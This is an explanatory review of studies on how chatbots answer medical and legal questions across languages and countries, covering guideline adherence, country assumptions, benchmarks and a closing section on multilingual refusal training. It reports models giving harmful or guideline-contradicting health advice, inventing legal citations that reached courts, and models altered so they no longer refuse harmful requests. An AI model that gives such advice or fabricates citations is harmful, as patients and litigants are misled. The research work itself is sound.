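In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in English and Arabic how people with diabetes should adjust their medicines while fasting. About 77% of answers in each language fully followed an international guideline. But 19 of 138 Arabic answers (13.8%) were harmful or contradicted the guideline, compared with 11 of 138 English ones (8.0%). The overall effect of language was not significant, and ChatGPT did worse in English. When the team repeated the questions two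 weeks later, only 67% of answers got the same accuracy score, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche collected 1,600 answers about drug doses for 100 elderly patients from four chatbots in October 2024 (*AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, 2026). The loss in German was small, with scores at most 4.8 points out of 100 higher in English. There is much less evidence on free-text advice in lower-resource languages, but Yang, Li and colleagues found that gaps persisted in open answers to 30 health questions in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba.

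### Depression and stigma in Chinese

When assessing mental health, a model may apply a different standard in each language even when it understands the text in both. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B rate the severity of depression in social media posts as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The posts were in English and were machine-translated into Chinese. Each model rated each post 30 times in each language, and the study used the most frequent rating.

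GPT-4o was about equally accurate in English (44.6%) and Chinese (43.3%), but it underestimated severity more often in Chinese (21.7%) than in English (18.5%). It underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The shift toward lower ratings in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe posts, and the "severe" category includes posts with clear suicidal intent. In both languages, both models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, so the lower ratings in Chinese also corrected some overestimates.

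Xu and Hu also asked the models whether conversations about a person with a mental illness contained stigma. In one conversation, a participant would be "on guard" around someone with depression in case they became violent. Qwen3 detected 54.7% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 44.1% in Chinese, while GPT-4o detected 46.6% and 42.8%. Neither model raised significantly more false alarms in one language than in the other. On questionnaires about stigma, both models generally chose more stigmatising answers in Chinese. For instance, GPT-4o agreed more with statements that seeing a therapist would make a person feel inadequate.

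Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned different social attitudes from Chinese and English text. The consistent direction of the results supports this, but translation may also contribute. With a different translation program, GPT-4o's imbalance shrank to 24 posts underestimated only in Chinese and 15 only in English, while Qwen3's remained strong. The reference ratings were also based on the English posts, and a Chinese psychiatrist might rate some of the translations differently.

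*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (2026) reports a similar shift in advice. Given the same description of a friend's condition, models rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist in English than in Chinese. A reviewer who read only the English answers would not know that Chinese-speaking users got this recommendation less often.

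## Medical answers that ought to differ between countries

People in different countries should sometimes get different answers to the same medical question. In the United States, a model should tell a healthy 47-year-old to start bowel cancer screening, because the recommended starting age there is 45. In France, the starting age is 50, so the model should tell the same person to wait. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals to choose between two positions on such differences, consistency and adaptation.

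### The case for each position

Supporters of consistency argue that a medical answer should not depend on the language of the question. A drug acts on the body the same way in every country, and doctors everywhere can read the same trials. If a model describes the drug less accurately in Hindi than in English, Hindi speakers are worse off. Jin and colleagues took this view when they compared health answers in four languages. Consistency also makes bias easier to detect. Some researchers add a patient's ethnicity to a question whose answer should not depend on it, and count any change in the answer as bias. If developers accept such changes as cultural adaptation, they may overlook stereotypes.

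Supporters of adaptation reply that what a patient should do depends not only on trial results but also on which tests and drugs are available, who pays for them and how the patient understands illness. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which medical models defaulted to Western treatments, although about 80% of people in Africa rely on herbal medicine for primary care. A model that leaves out herbal remedies may miss one the patient is already taking.

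Most multilingual medical tests treat the same answer as correct in every language. Often their makers have little material in other languages, so they translate an existing test and keep its answers. Bui and colleagues point to two tests based on a Spanish licensing exam, where the test makers did not ask doctors in other countries whether the answers were correct there.

### One disease, different treatment thresholds

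Osteoporosis is a loss of bone density that makes fractures more likely. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK all define it the same way, but their guidelines differ on how doctors should estimate fracture risk and whom they should treat, partly because their health systems pay for different things (Cortet, Guañabens and colleagues, 2024, *Similarities and differences between European guidelines for the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*).

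US doctors use FRAX, a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of fracture from about ten variables. *Updates on the Role of DXA* gives the treatment thresholds of the Bone Health and Osteoporosis Foundation, a US organisation. The foundation recommends treatment for anyone with a T-score of −2.5 or lower. It also recommends treatment for people with a T-score between −1.0 and −2.5 if their ten-year risk is at least 20% for a major fracture (hip, spine, upper arm or forearm) or at least 3% for a hip fracture.

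German doctors follow the DVO, an umbrella organisation of German-speaking bone-research societies. The DVO now bases its treatment advice on a patient's risk of a hip or spinal fracture over the next three years (Pfeil and Lange, 2024, *Update DVO-Leitlinie 2023*). It recommends treatment once the risk reaches 3%, usually with drugs that slow bone loss. Doctors can consider bone-building drugs from 5% and should start treatment with them from 10%.

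Both countries have a 3% threshold, but it refers to hip fractures over ten years in the United States and to hip or spinal fractures over three years in Germany. If a model mixed up the two, its answer would still look right to anyone who remembered only the number.

Suppose a woman has a T-score of −1.8 and a ten-year FRAX risk of 12% for a major fracture and 2% for a hip fracture. She is below both US risk thresholds for treatment. But *Prevalence of Low Bone Density and Fracture Risk* (Bischoff, Sewerin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that puts the German threshold for women at about 10% for a major fracture on the FRAX scale. By that estimate, a German doctor would offer her treatment. Such cases may be fairly common. Of the 58 German patients with an inflammatory spinal disease in the paper's sample, 15 had a major-fracture risk between 10% and 20%, though some of them may have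 exceeded the US threshold for hip fractures.

Austria is an exception to the difference that Bui and colleagues describe between the United States and the German-speaking countries. *Osteoporosis*, the 2024 guideline of the Austrian Society for Bone and Mineral Research, recommends FRAX with the country set to Austria and keeps the ten-year period, on the grounds that shorter periods add nothing. A model that applied the DVO's rule to every question in German would therefore give Austrians the wrong advice.

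### Who should have a bowel cancer test

*Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* (Nakajima, Saito and Nishikawa, 2026) compares the latest official guidelines in seven wealthy countries. Sigmoidoscopy, one of the tests in the table, examines only the lower part of the bowel.

| Country | Ages | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 40–74 | Stool test every 1–2 years |
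| United States | 45–75 | A choice of stool tests, CT scan, sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy |
| Canada | 50–74 | Stool test every 2 years or sigmoidoscopy every 10 |
| France | 50–74 | Stool test every 2 years |
| Germany | From 50 | Colonoscopy every 10 years, sigmoidoscopy every 5 or stool test every 1–2 |
| Italy | 50–69 | Stool test every 2 years, or one sigmoidoscopy at 55–64 |
| United Kingdom | 51–65 | Stool test every 2 years |

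The UK's 2018 guideline gives 50–74 as the ideal age range for bowel cancer screening, but limits screening to 51–65 because hospitals could not do enough colonoscopies to follow up positive tests. A model could not work out that limit from trial results, and the right answer would change if hospitals could do more colonoscopies. Rules also vary within countries. For example, one Canadian province starts screening at 45.

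Models do not reliably follow these rules. In April 2025, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, asked ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries about 54 cases of bowel cancer screening and follow-up. Its advice fully matched local guidance in 63.0% of cases in Italy, 55.6% in the UK, 50.0% in Canada and 40.7% in Romania. The language of the question hardly mattered. Asking in Italian instead of English added one correct answer, and asking in Romanian left the total unchanged.

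Newer models still do better on American guidance. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) generated 731 cases from 82 topics on which the US and international editions of a reference work for doctors differ. Each case has one set of correct answers for the US edition and another for the international edition. Gemini models scored 4.2 percentage points higher on the international answers when they could search the web, but they did much better when they were given the right guideline. The international edition combines guidance from several countries, so these scores don't measure how well the models know any one country's guidance.

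### Indian advice and an American answer key

Graders can also penalise a correct local answer. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) scored 244 answers from Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. It used HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which an automated grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. The scores were low, although local health-care providers had rated several of the answers highly.

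One question asked whether it is legal to breastfeed in public. The chatbot replied that India has no specific law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but the grader marked this wrong because the criterion required the answer to mention legal protection in the United States. When asked how much a contraceptive coil costs, the chatbot said that government hospitals fit it free and pharmacies sell it for about 150 to 300 rupees. The criterion required details of US insurance and prices that can reach $1,300 or more. Neither question named a country. The test was in English, so language cannot explain the low scores.

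Some of the lost points were deserved. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, cried every day and could not sleep well. Myna Bolo suggested talking to family or friends, warm turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and seeing a doctor if the feelings did not go away. The answer lost points on HealthBench because it gave no examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot should not suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, but this woman may need prompt care in any country. They discuss seven examples and do not count how many low scores were undeserved.

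### What professionals prefer

Bui and colleagues asked 170 medical professionals, 121 language-technology researchers and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States to choose between two statements. The first was that the language of a question should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current science. The second was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow that culture's medical practices.

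At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany and 53% in Spain chose consistency, while 57% in the United States chose adaptation. The German and US medical groups differed significantly from each other, but only the German group differed significantly from an even split. The language-technology researchers favoured consistency by 61% to 39% on average, with no significant majority in any country.

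Bui and colleagues suggest that US medicine pays more attention to cultural differences. As evidence, they show that the United States has the highest share of medical papers on cultural topics, followed by Spain and then Germany, and that support for adaptation follows the same order. But with only three countries, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six.

The forced choice between two statements hid a view that many respondents may hold. Of the 44 relevant comments, 13 proposed keeping the medical content the same and adapting only how the model explains it. Another eight objected that language and culture are different. Neither of the two statements suited someone who wants the answer to follow the rules of the patient's country, whatever the language. Respondents could write their own answers, but Bui and colleagues assigned these to one of the two positions or left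 them out.

The survey also covered only wealthy countries, and support for adaptation may be stronger where traditional medicine plays a larger part in care. The medical group was not limited to doctors, since 17 of the 60 German respondents had only a school-leaving or vocational qualification. Most importantly, the survey measured only preferences, and Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether patients make better decisions with consistent or adapted answers.

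Asking models instead of people would have given a misleading result. Bui and colleagues put the same question to 11 open models and told them to answer as members of each profession. Models answering as medical professionals chose consistency 84% of the time, while 54% of real medical professionals did. Models answering as language-technology researchers chose it 80% of the time, compared with 61% of real researchers. Only the simulated anthropologists came close to the real ones. The largest error was for US medical professionals, whom the models simulated in English. The simulated professionals chose consistency in 212 of 220 runs (96%), but only 43% of the real ones did. One model's answer also varied with the language. Without an assigned profession, Aya Expanse always chose adaptation in English and German and always chose consistency in Spanish.

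### Why language is a poor stand-in for location

A question always shows its language but often not the country it comes from, so a model may infer the country from the language. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca, Mexico, or a patient in Buenos Aires. In Spain, doctors judge fracture risk mainly from bone scans and earlier fractures, and the FRAX risk calculator is little used. In rural Oaxaca, the nearest scanner may be far away. Argentina recommends a stool test for colorectal cancer every two years from age 50 to 75, according to *Advances in colorectal cancer screening and detection*, whereas a Spanish speaker in Los Angeles should start screening at 45.

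Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested whether a model makes this kind of guess. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same description of a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision and nausea 30 times in each of six languages. The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in all six, but recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Hindi or Japanese. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the rate in Hindi to 73%, and placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the rate in English to 7%.

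Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and follows that country's customs. This can only be part of the explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every version placed the patient in the United States. The experiment covered one model and one set of symptoms, and no clinicians judged which recommendation was right.

Stating the country can also change answers that it should not affect. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small models the data of 284 people in Bangladesh and changed only the stated country. The number of people that Qwen3 8B identified as having chronic kidney disease fell from 65 to as few as 50. Countries with similar disease patterns or health systems did not get similar results, so the model's information about each country does not fully explain the changes. A developer who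 adds a question about where the patient lives, as Wong recommends, still has to check how the reply affects the model's answers.

### Sorting questions for review

Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates questions with one answer everywhere from those whose answers may vary. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a newer version of the INCLUDE exam benchmark, offers a simple rule for telling them apart, which is to consider whether the answer would be the same wherever someone asked. Questions about anatomy or how a drug works have the same answer everywhere. Two questions on the same topic can still differ in this respect. "What is osteoporosis?" has one answer everywhere, but the answer to "Do I need treatment for it?" depends on where the person is asking.

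If a medical question has the same correct answer in every country, but the answers in two languages differ in medical content, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. A professional who reads the user's language can compare the answer with a verified English one, looking for a changed dose, a missing "not" or a wrong term. This reviewer does not need to know how the local health system works.

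When the correct answer depends on national guidelines, agreement with the English version doesn't show that an answer is correct. The reviewer needs to know where the patient lives and have the current guideline. The model's own references are not a reliable way to find it. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or organisation. A reviewer's memory may not be enough either. In a study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary care doctors wrote treatment and test plans, and only 50.5% of the plans fully followed the recommendations. This rose to 70.0% after the doctors saw a model's suggestions.

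Such an answer can also go out of date after it has been approved. A German answer about ten-year fracture risk that was correct in early 2023 was outdated by the end of that year. In some cases, a country has no national guideline to check an answer against. Italy and Romania had none for some of the cases in Zeng and colleagues' test, so local surgeons had to decide what counted as correct.

For other questions, the medical advice should be the same everywhere but the wording should differ. One HealthBench user asked whether to worry about a period that was almost two weeks late. The chatbot Myna Bolo listed common causes and suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", while HealthBench's criteria called for explicitly recommending a test if the user was sexually active. Dey and colleagues consider the chatbot's wording equivalent and more tactful in India, where sex before marriage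 is taboo. The reviewer has to judge whether a young woman reading it would understand that she should take a test. A nurse who works in the community may be better able to judge this than a specialist.

Many answers need all three checks. Another HealthBench user asked which fish are safe to eat during pregnancy. Mercury is a danger to the baby in every country, but the fish on sale and the clearest way to explain the risk differ. The chatbot Myna Bolo named fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, while HealthBench's criteria called for a list of high-mercury fish to avoid, including shark and swordfish. Dey and colleagues attribute the low score to a list made for the US market. But the chatbot named no high-mercury fish to avoid, and a reviewer who attributed the whole difference to local diet would miss this omission.

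## Legal questions and the choice of country

Most legal answers differ between countries, as some medical answers do. If a question about unemployment benefit or the minimum wage names no country, a model can ask where the user lives, give a general answer, compare several countries or assume one. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) of Brown University tested how often seven models assume a country and whether the country they assume depends on the language of the question.

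### Sixty questions without a country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as income tax, public pensions and legal aid. They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Chinese versions. They tested four models from US developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Llama) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek and two small Qwen models).

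Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator labelled each response by hand with the country whose rules it used. A response that referred to the US tax agency counted as American even if it never mentioned the United States.

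The table combines the results for all seven models, in per cent.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country or region | Several countries, or none in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 71.7 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 47.9 |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.3 |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 53.1 |
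| Give one answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 8.8 |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 43.3 |

All seven models used Chinese rules more often in Chinese and US rules more often in English, whatever instruction they were given. The developer's home country mattered much less than the language. The four American models used US rules in fewer than 1% of their Chinese responses.

Without an added instruction, models used US rules in about a quarter of English responses and Chinese rules in about half of Chinese ones. They compared several countries in 46% of English responses and 12% of Chinese ones. When told to give one answer, they used US rules in 74.5% of English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of Chinese ones. The instruction therefore accounts for most of the 74.5%, which makes the English default look stronger than the Chinese one.

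### A Chinese-speaking worker in Germany

One of the 60 prompts is about unemployment insurance. Suppose a worker in Germany loses a job and asks a model about this insurance in Chinese. If this topic follows the average, a model with no added instruction will describe China's system about half the time and Germany's hardly ever. Only one of the 420 Chinese responses in this condition used the rules of a single country other than China or the United States.

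The Chinese rules would give the worker a wrong idea of how much money to expect. German unemployment benefit is normally 60% of previous net pay, whereas local governments in China set the amount. The worker has to mention Germany, because asking in English would not help much either. Only five of 420 English responses used the rules of another single country or region.

A model that assumes Chinese rules when asked a question in Chinese is usually right, because most people who write in Chinese live in China. Assuming US rules for a question in English is riskier. Migrants and international students are most likely to get the wrong country's rules, and they may know too little about local institutions to notice.

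The audit measures which country models default to when they have almost no context. The prompts are noun phrases, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", whereas a real user might mention a German employer or a wage in euros. A longer conversation would also leave room for a clarifying question about the country. The audit covers only English and Chinese, and the default may be weaker in Spanish or Arabic, which many countries share. Wang and Suresh did not check whether the answers were correct for the assumed country, or whether anyone acted on them.

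One annotator labelled all the responses. A second bilingual annotator relabelled 150 of them without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on 125 (83.3%). Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78. About one label in six is therefore open to dispute, but random mistakes could not produce differences between languages as large as these. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because both annotators could see the language of each response and may have expected Chinese text to be about China.

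Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location when the answer depends on it. If it has to answer first, it should briefly outline how the rules differ between countries, or state at the start which country its answer applies to. They acknowledge that frequent questions would annoy users, and did not test any of these remedies. Wong suggested the same for medical questions, but Munira and Kabir found that naming a country can also change answers that should stay the same.

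### The same facts under three legal systems

A model that knows the worker lives in Germany must still know German law and not confuse it with the law of other countries. A benchmark published in August 2026 tests both abilities. It contains 385 sets of facts from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law, each with the outcome under the laws of China, California and Germany. Legal professionals reviewed the answers and the legal provisions that support them.

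One case concerns a minor who buys an online membership. In general terms, Chinese and German law make a large purchase of this kind depend on a parent's approval, while California lets the minor make the contract and cancel it later. The benchmark tests such a case in three ways:

- A single-country question names one place, for example by asking whether the contract is valid under German law.
- A comparison question covers all three places, and the model has to get all three outcomes right.
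- A matching question tests whether the model assigns each outcome to the right place. A model that gave Germany the Californian right to cancel would fail.

The table shows results for six of the 17 models, in per cent. The citation scores measure how well the provisions a model cites match those in the reference answer.

| Model | Single-country questions | Comparison questions | Matching questions, all three right | Citation score, single-country | Citation score, matching |
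|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 | 48.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 25.8 |

The near-perfect scores on single-country questions are partly a result of how the items were chosen. The benchmark includes only items on which three models had agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest questions. A score of 99.6% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 would answer almost every question about German law correctly.

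GPT-5.6 had low matching scores, but it may have lost many points because it misread the task or answered in the wrong form. It matched the Chinese outcome correctly in 47.6% of items, the Californian in 46.6% and the German in 50.7%, and it got all three right in 43.7%. If these figures cover the same items, it got all three wrong in at least 42% of them and one or two right in at most 14%. A model that only confused Chinese with German law would still have matched California correctly. Llama 3.3, a much older model, got California right 77.8% of the time.

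Claude Opus 4.8's errors look more like real confusion between legal systems. It matched each of the three places correctly in 91.8% to 95.5% of items, and all three in 86.9%.

Some smaller models were much less accurate about one place than another, even when the question named the place. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of single-country questions correctly for China and 89.6% for California, but only 57.1% for Germany. This model would still be unreliable for a user in Germany even if it asked for the user's location.

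The benchmark reports scores by place, not by language, so it can't show whether a model answers the same question about German law better in English than in German.

### Right answers with the wrong law

All the models in the table were much better at choosing the right outcome than at citing the law behind it. The citation score, known as F1, combines the share of a model's citations that are correct with the share of the expected provisions that it cites:

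F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference answer lists two provisions, and the model cites three, only one of which is on that list. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall 1/2, so its score is 40%. The other two may be real provisions that do not support the answer, or relevant ones that the reference answer leaves out, so a low score does not mean that the model invented them.

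The benchmark also has a combined score, which equals the citation score when the outcome is right and zero when it is wrong. On matching questions, GPT-5.6 averaged 16.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 45.2%. Giving models relevant legal texts to read improved the combined score only a little. Fine-tuning small models on the benchmark's training questions helped much more.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) divides legal errors by language models into four kinds: citing a provision that does not exist, citing a repealed version, applying the law of the wrong country and reasoning invalidly from the law. Searching a database can catch an invented provision, but a search that only checks whether a law exists would miss the error if an answer to the worker in Germany cited a genuine Chinese statute.

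Even the rate of invented citations is hard to measure. The paper checked the same model-written text against two versions of a national register of court decisions. With the May 2026 version, 15% to 21% of citations seemed to be invented. With a version built from the same source ten weeks later, only 0.1% to 1.1% did, and the four systems tested ranked in a different order. The first version had evidently left out many real citations. This problem could be worse in countries with less complete public records, where correct local citations would more often look false.

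Language models still invent citations often enough to cause problems in court. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving false AI-generated material, 1,264 of them from 2026. The increase partly reflects wider use of AI, so it doesn't show that models are getting worse.

A controlled test gives better evidence about the models themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of invented citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented significantly more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

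### One language, three cities

Tests in different languages often use the law of different countries, so a low score may reflect either the language or the country. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) kept the language constant. They took 100 real legal problems from an online forum, including disputes over rented homes, jobs and child custody, and removed any clues to location. They then asked three models from late 2024 about each problem in English, setting it in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

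The models had to answer each legal problem, name the relevant law and its exact provision, and summarise it. Each model responded ten times to every problem for each city, and two lawyers compared the most frequent response with the text of the law. They found errors in 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Major errors occurred in 24%, 37% and 46% of responses, respectively.

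Some of the minor errors would do little harm. One model, asked how long a landlord in Los Angeles could keep a deposit, correctly answered 21 days but cited the subsection next to the right one. Major errors included summaries unrelated to the law. A model asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before trial cited a provision on appeals by offenders whose parole has been revoked. Only 0.5% of responses named a law that did not exist, so most errors involved a wrong provision or a false summary of a real law.

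Within Australia, the models did better on federal law than on the state law of New South Wales. Responses that cited the federal Fair Work Act contained errors 39.4% of the time. The models cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times, and every response that cited it contained an error.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models were trained on more text about the laws of larger places. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million. California also gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may make the right provision easier to find. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Having fewer laws to search can't be the whole explanation, because the models did worse on Sydney than on London.

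The 16-point difference between Los Angeles and Sydney cannot come from language. If a test had compared Californian law in English with the law of a smaller country in its own language, a gap of this size could easily have been mistaken for a language effect. All three models are now out of date, and newer ones may make fewer errors in all three cities.

The more often a model gave exactly the same response in ten attempts at a question, the less likely that response was to be wrong. Piratla and colleagues similarly found that wrong answers tend to vary.

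### One country's law, several languages

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the country constant and changed the language, using 16,493 multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese professional exams. A model translated the questions from Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, into English and into Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. GPT-4o's average accuracy was similar in all three versions, but its results on individual statutes shifted. An average can hide such shifts when gains on one law offset losses on another.

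Some Taiwanese rules were difficult for every model. In one question, a widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then dies and leaves 3 million. The models had to work out how much of the estate goes to the son who studied abroad. Taiwanese law adds the gift for the business back to the estate but not the gift for study, so the total is 4.5 million and each son's share is 2.25 million. The son with the shop has already received 1.5 million of his share, so he gets 0.75 million from the estate and his brother gets 2.25 million. Eleven of the 13 models split the 3 million equally, and the other two gave the son who studied abroad only 0.75 million.

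An equal split sounds fair and may be right in other countries, so a reviewer who did not know the Taiwanese rule would have no reason to question that answer, even with a good translation.

Machine translation can also change the meaning of a question. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) uses 199 questions from the Bangladeshi bar exam in Bangla and in English. An automated check flagged eight of them because translation appeared to have changed the answer. No legal expert reviewed the English versions, so some of the eight may have been flagged wrongly, and the check may have missed other errors.

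English isn't always the best language for legal tasks. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini and Llama models on legal and general tasks in up to 15 languages. Results in English usually varied less from one run to the next, but answers in other languages were sometimes more accurate. Scores tended to be higher in languages with sentence structure closer to English. The models were small or early versions, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

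### Vietnamese labour law in English

A foreign worker or employer may have to ask in English about a law that exists only in the local language. In *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 231 questions in Vietnamese and English. Their system searched 953 articles of Vietnamese law and passed the five best matches to Qwen3-8B, which wrote the answer.

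The search found 39.6% of the articles needed for a correct answer when questions were in Vietnamese and 35.8% when they were in English. Translating the English questions into Vietnamese first raised the second figure to 39.4%. Asking in English therefore lowered the share found by only about 4 percentage points, while the search missed more than 60% of the necessary articles in either language. These figures are also too high, because different laws use the same article numbers and the test counted any article with a matching number as correct.

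The choice of search method mattered far more. When the question was in English, a method that matches individual words found only 3.2% of the articles, because English and Vietnamese texts share few words. The 35.8% came from a method that compares meanings.

Small differences in wording can change a worker's rights. One answer put minimum pay during probation at 85% of the wage for the worker's old job, but the law sets it at 85% of the wage for the job the worker is doing on probation.

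Two graduate students with Vietnamese legal training rated answers to 27 of the questions from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For legal correctness, answers in Vietnamese averaged 2.98, and the averages for the three ways of answering in English ranged from 2.78 to 3.07. The answers seem to have been mediocre in both languages, and with so few questions, the ratings don't clearly show that asking in English made them worse.

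The automatic scores were misleading. An automated grader judged whether each answer followed from the articles that the search had found, but answers that it rated highly tended to get lower marks from the students for factual grounding. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when the search has found the wrong article, a model can follow it faithfully and give an answer that looks well supported but is legally wrong.

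### The right country but the wrong year

Naming the country is not always enough, because laws change. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions by Thai courts and found that 50.7% cited law that has since changed, as did 67.1% of Supreme Court decisions.

In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age payment from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 version of the law includes siblings when there are no closer relatives. A model using the current text answered that the sister should receive the money, which contradicts the court's decision under the earlier law. A local lawyer would first have to ask when the woman died to determine which version applies.

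Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much such changes matter by giving 13 open models either the version in force at the time or the current one. When a law had been amended, answers based on the later version scored an average of 0.25 points lower out of 10. The drop was 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and zero where only the wording had. When a law had since been repealed, the current collection had no text of it for the models to read, and their answers scored 0.79 points lower.

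They also ranked 33 current models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. The best scored 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the law in force at the time, and the best open model scored 6.39. The top models invented almost no citations, so they must have lost most of their points for other reasons, such as citing an unsuitable provision or misapplying the law to the facts. Only five of the open models could recall any Thai law without a search tool. Adding the tool improved 27 of the 33 models and made six worse.

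Even the best current models make substantial errors on these questions about Thai law. The questions are all in Thai, so the benchmark does not measure a gap between languages. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 other legal benchmarks, and none graded models on whether they used the right version of the law.

### When the test contains the answer

Public court records make it easy to build legal tests in many languages, because courts already label each decision with details such as the type of court. Ovcharov (2026) found in *Multi-Legal-Bench* that the text of a decision often contains the same label. A Polish judgment, for example, is headed with the word for "judgment".

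Ovcharov compared language models with a simple program that only looks for these labels. One Dutch task was to distinguish court rulings from the opinions of a senior legal adviser to the Supreme Court. The program got 96% right, compared with 50% for always choosing the same answer. On a French task with three types of court, it got 84% right, compared with 33% for always choosing the same answer.

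Qwen3 32B and Claude Sonnet 5 looked equally good on the original documents. Removing the labels lowered Qwen3 32B's score on the Dutch task from 99.8% to 52.3%, little better than guessing, which shows how much it relied on them. Claude Sonnet 5's score barely fell, so it could do the task without the labels.

High scores on such tests in several languages are therefore weak evidence that a model understands several legal systems. Differences in scores between countries may also reflect how often their court documents include the answer. Predicting the outcome of French cases was much harder because Ovcharov gave the models only the facts, without the ruling. The best model got 44.2% right.

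Ovcharov's first version also contained a scoring error that looked like a language gap. The scoring program's answer key listed Czech words without accents, so the program accepted "usneseni" but rejected the correct spelling, "usnesení", which means a procedural decision. Accuracy on that Czech task seemed to range from 0.3% to 74.8%, depending on the model. After Ovcharov corrected the program, the same models scored between 69.8% and 93.1%.

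## Safety training in English, tested in twelve languages

A model can refuse to help with a fraud in Taiwan without knowing Taiwanese law, which it would need to know to divide an estate there. Refusals might therefore carry over from English more easily than legal or medical answers do. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this in 12 European languages with two Llama models, which have 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters.

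The researchers started with versions of the models that other developers had altered so that they no longer reliably refused harmful requests. They retrained these versions on a new dataset, RefusEU, using English alone or several languages, and measured how much this restored their refusals of such requests.

RefusEU covers 14 categories of harm, including fraud, privacy violations and election tampering. Language models wrote the harmful requests in each language, each with one answer that declines and one that complies. Each language has 2,889 of these pairs for training and 1,400 separate requests for testing.

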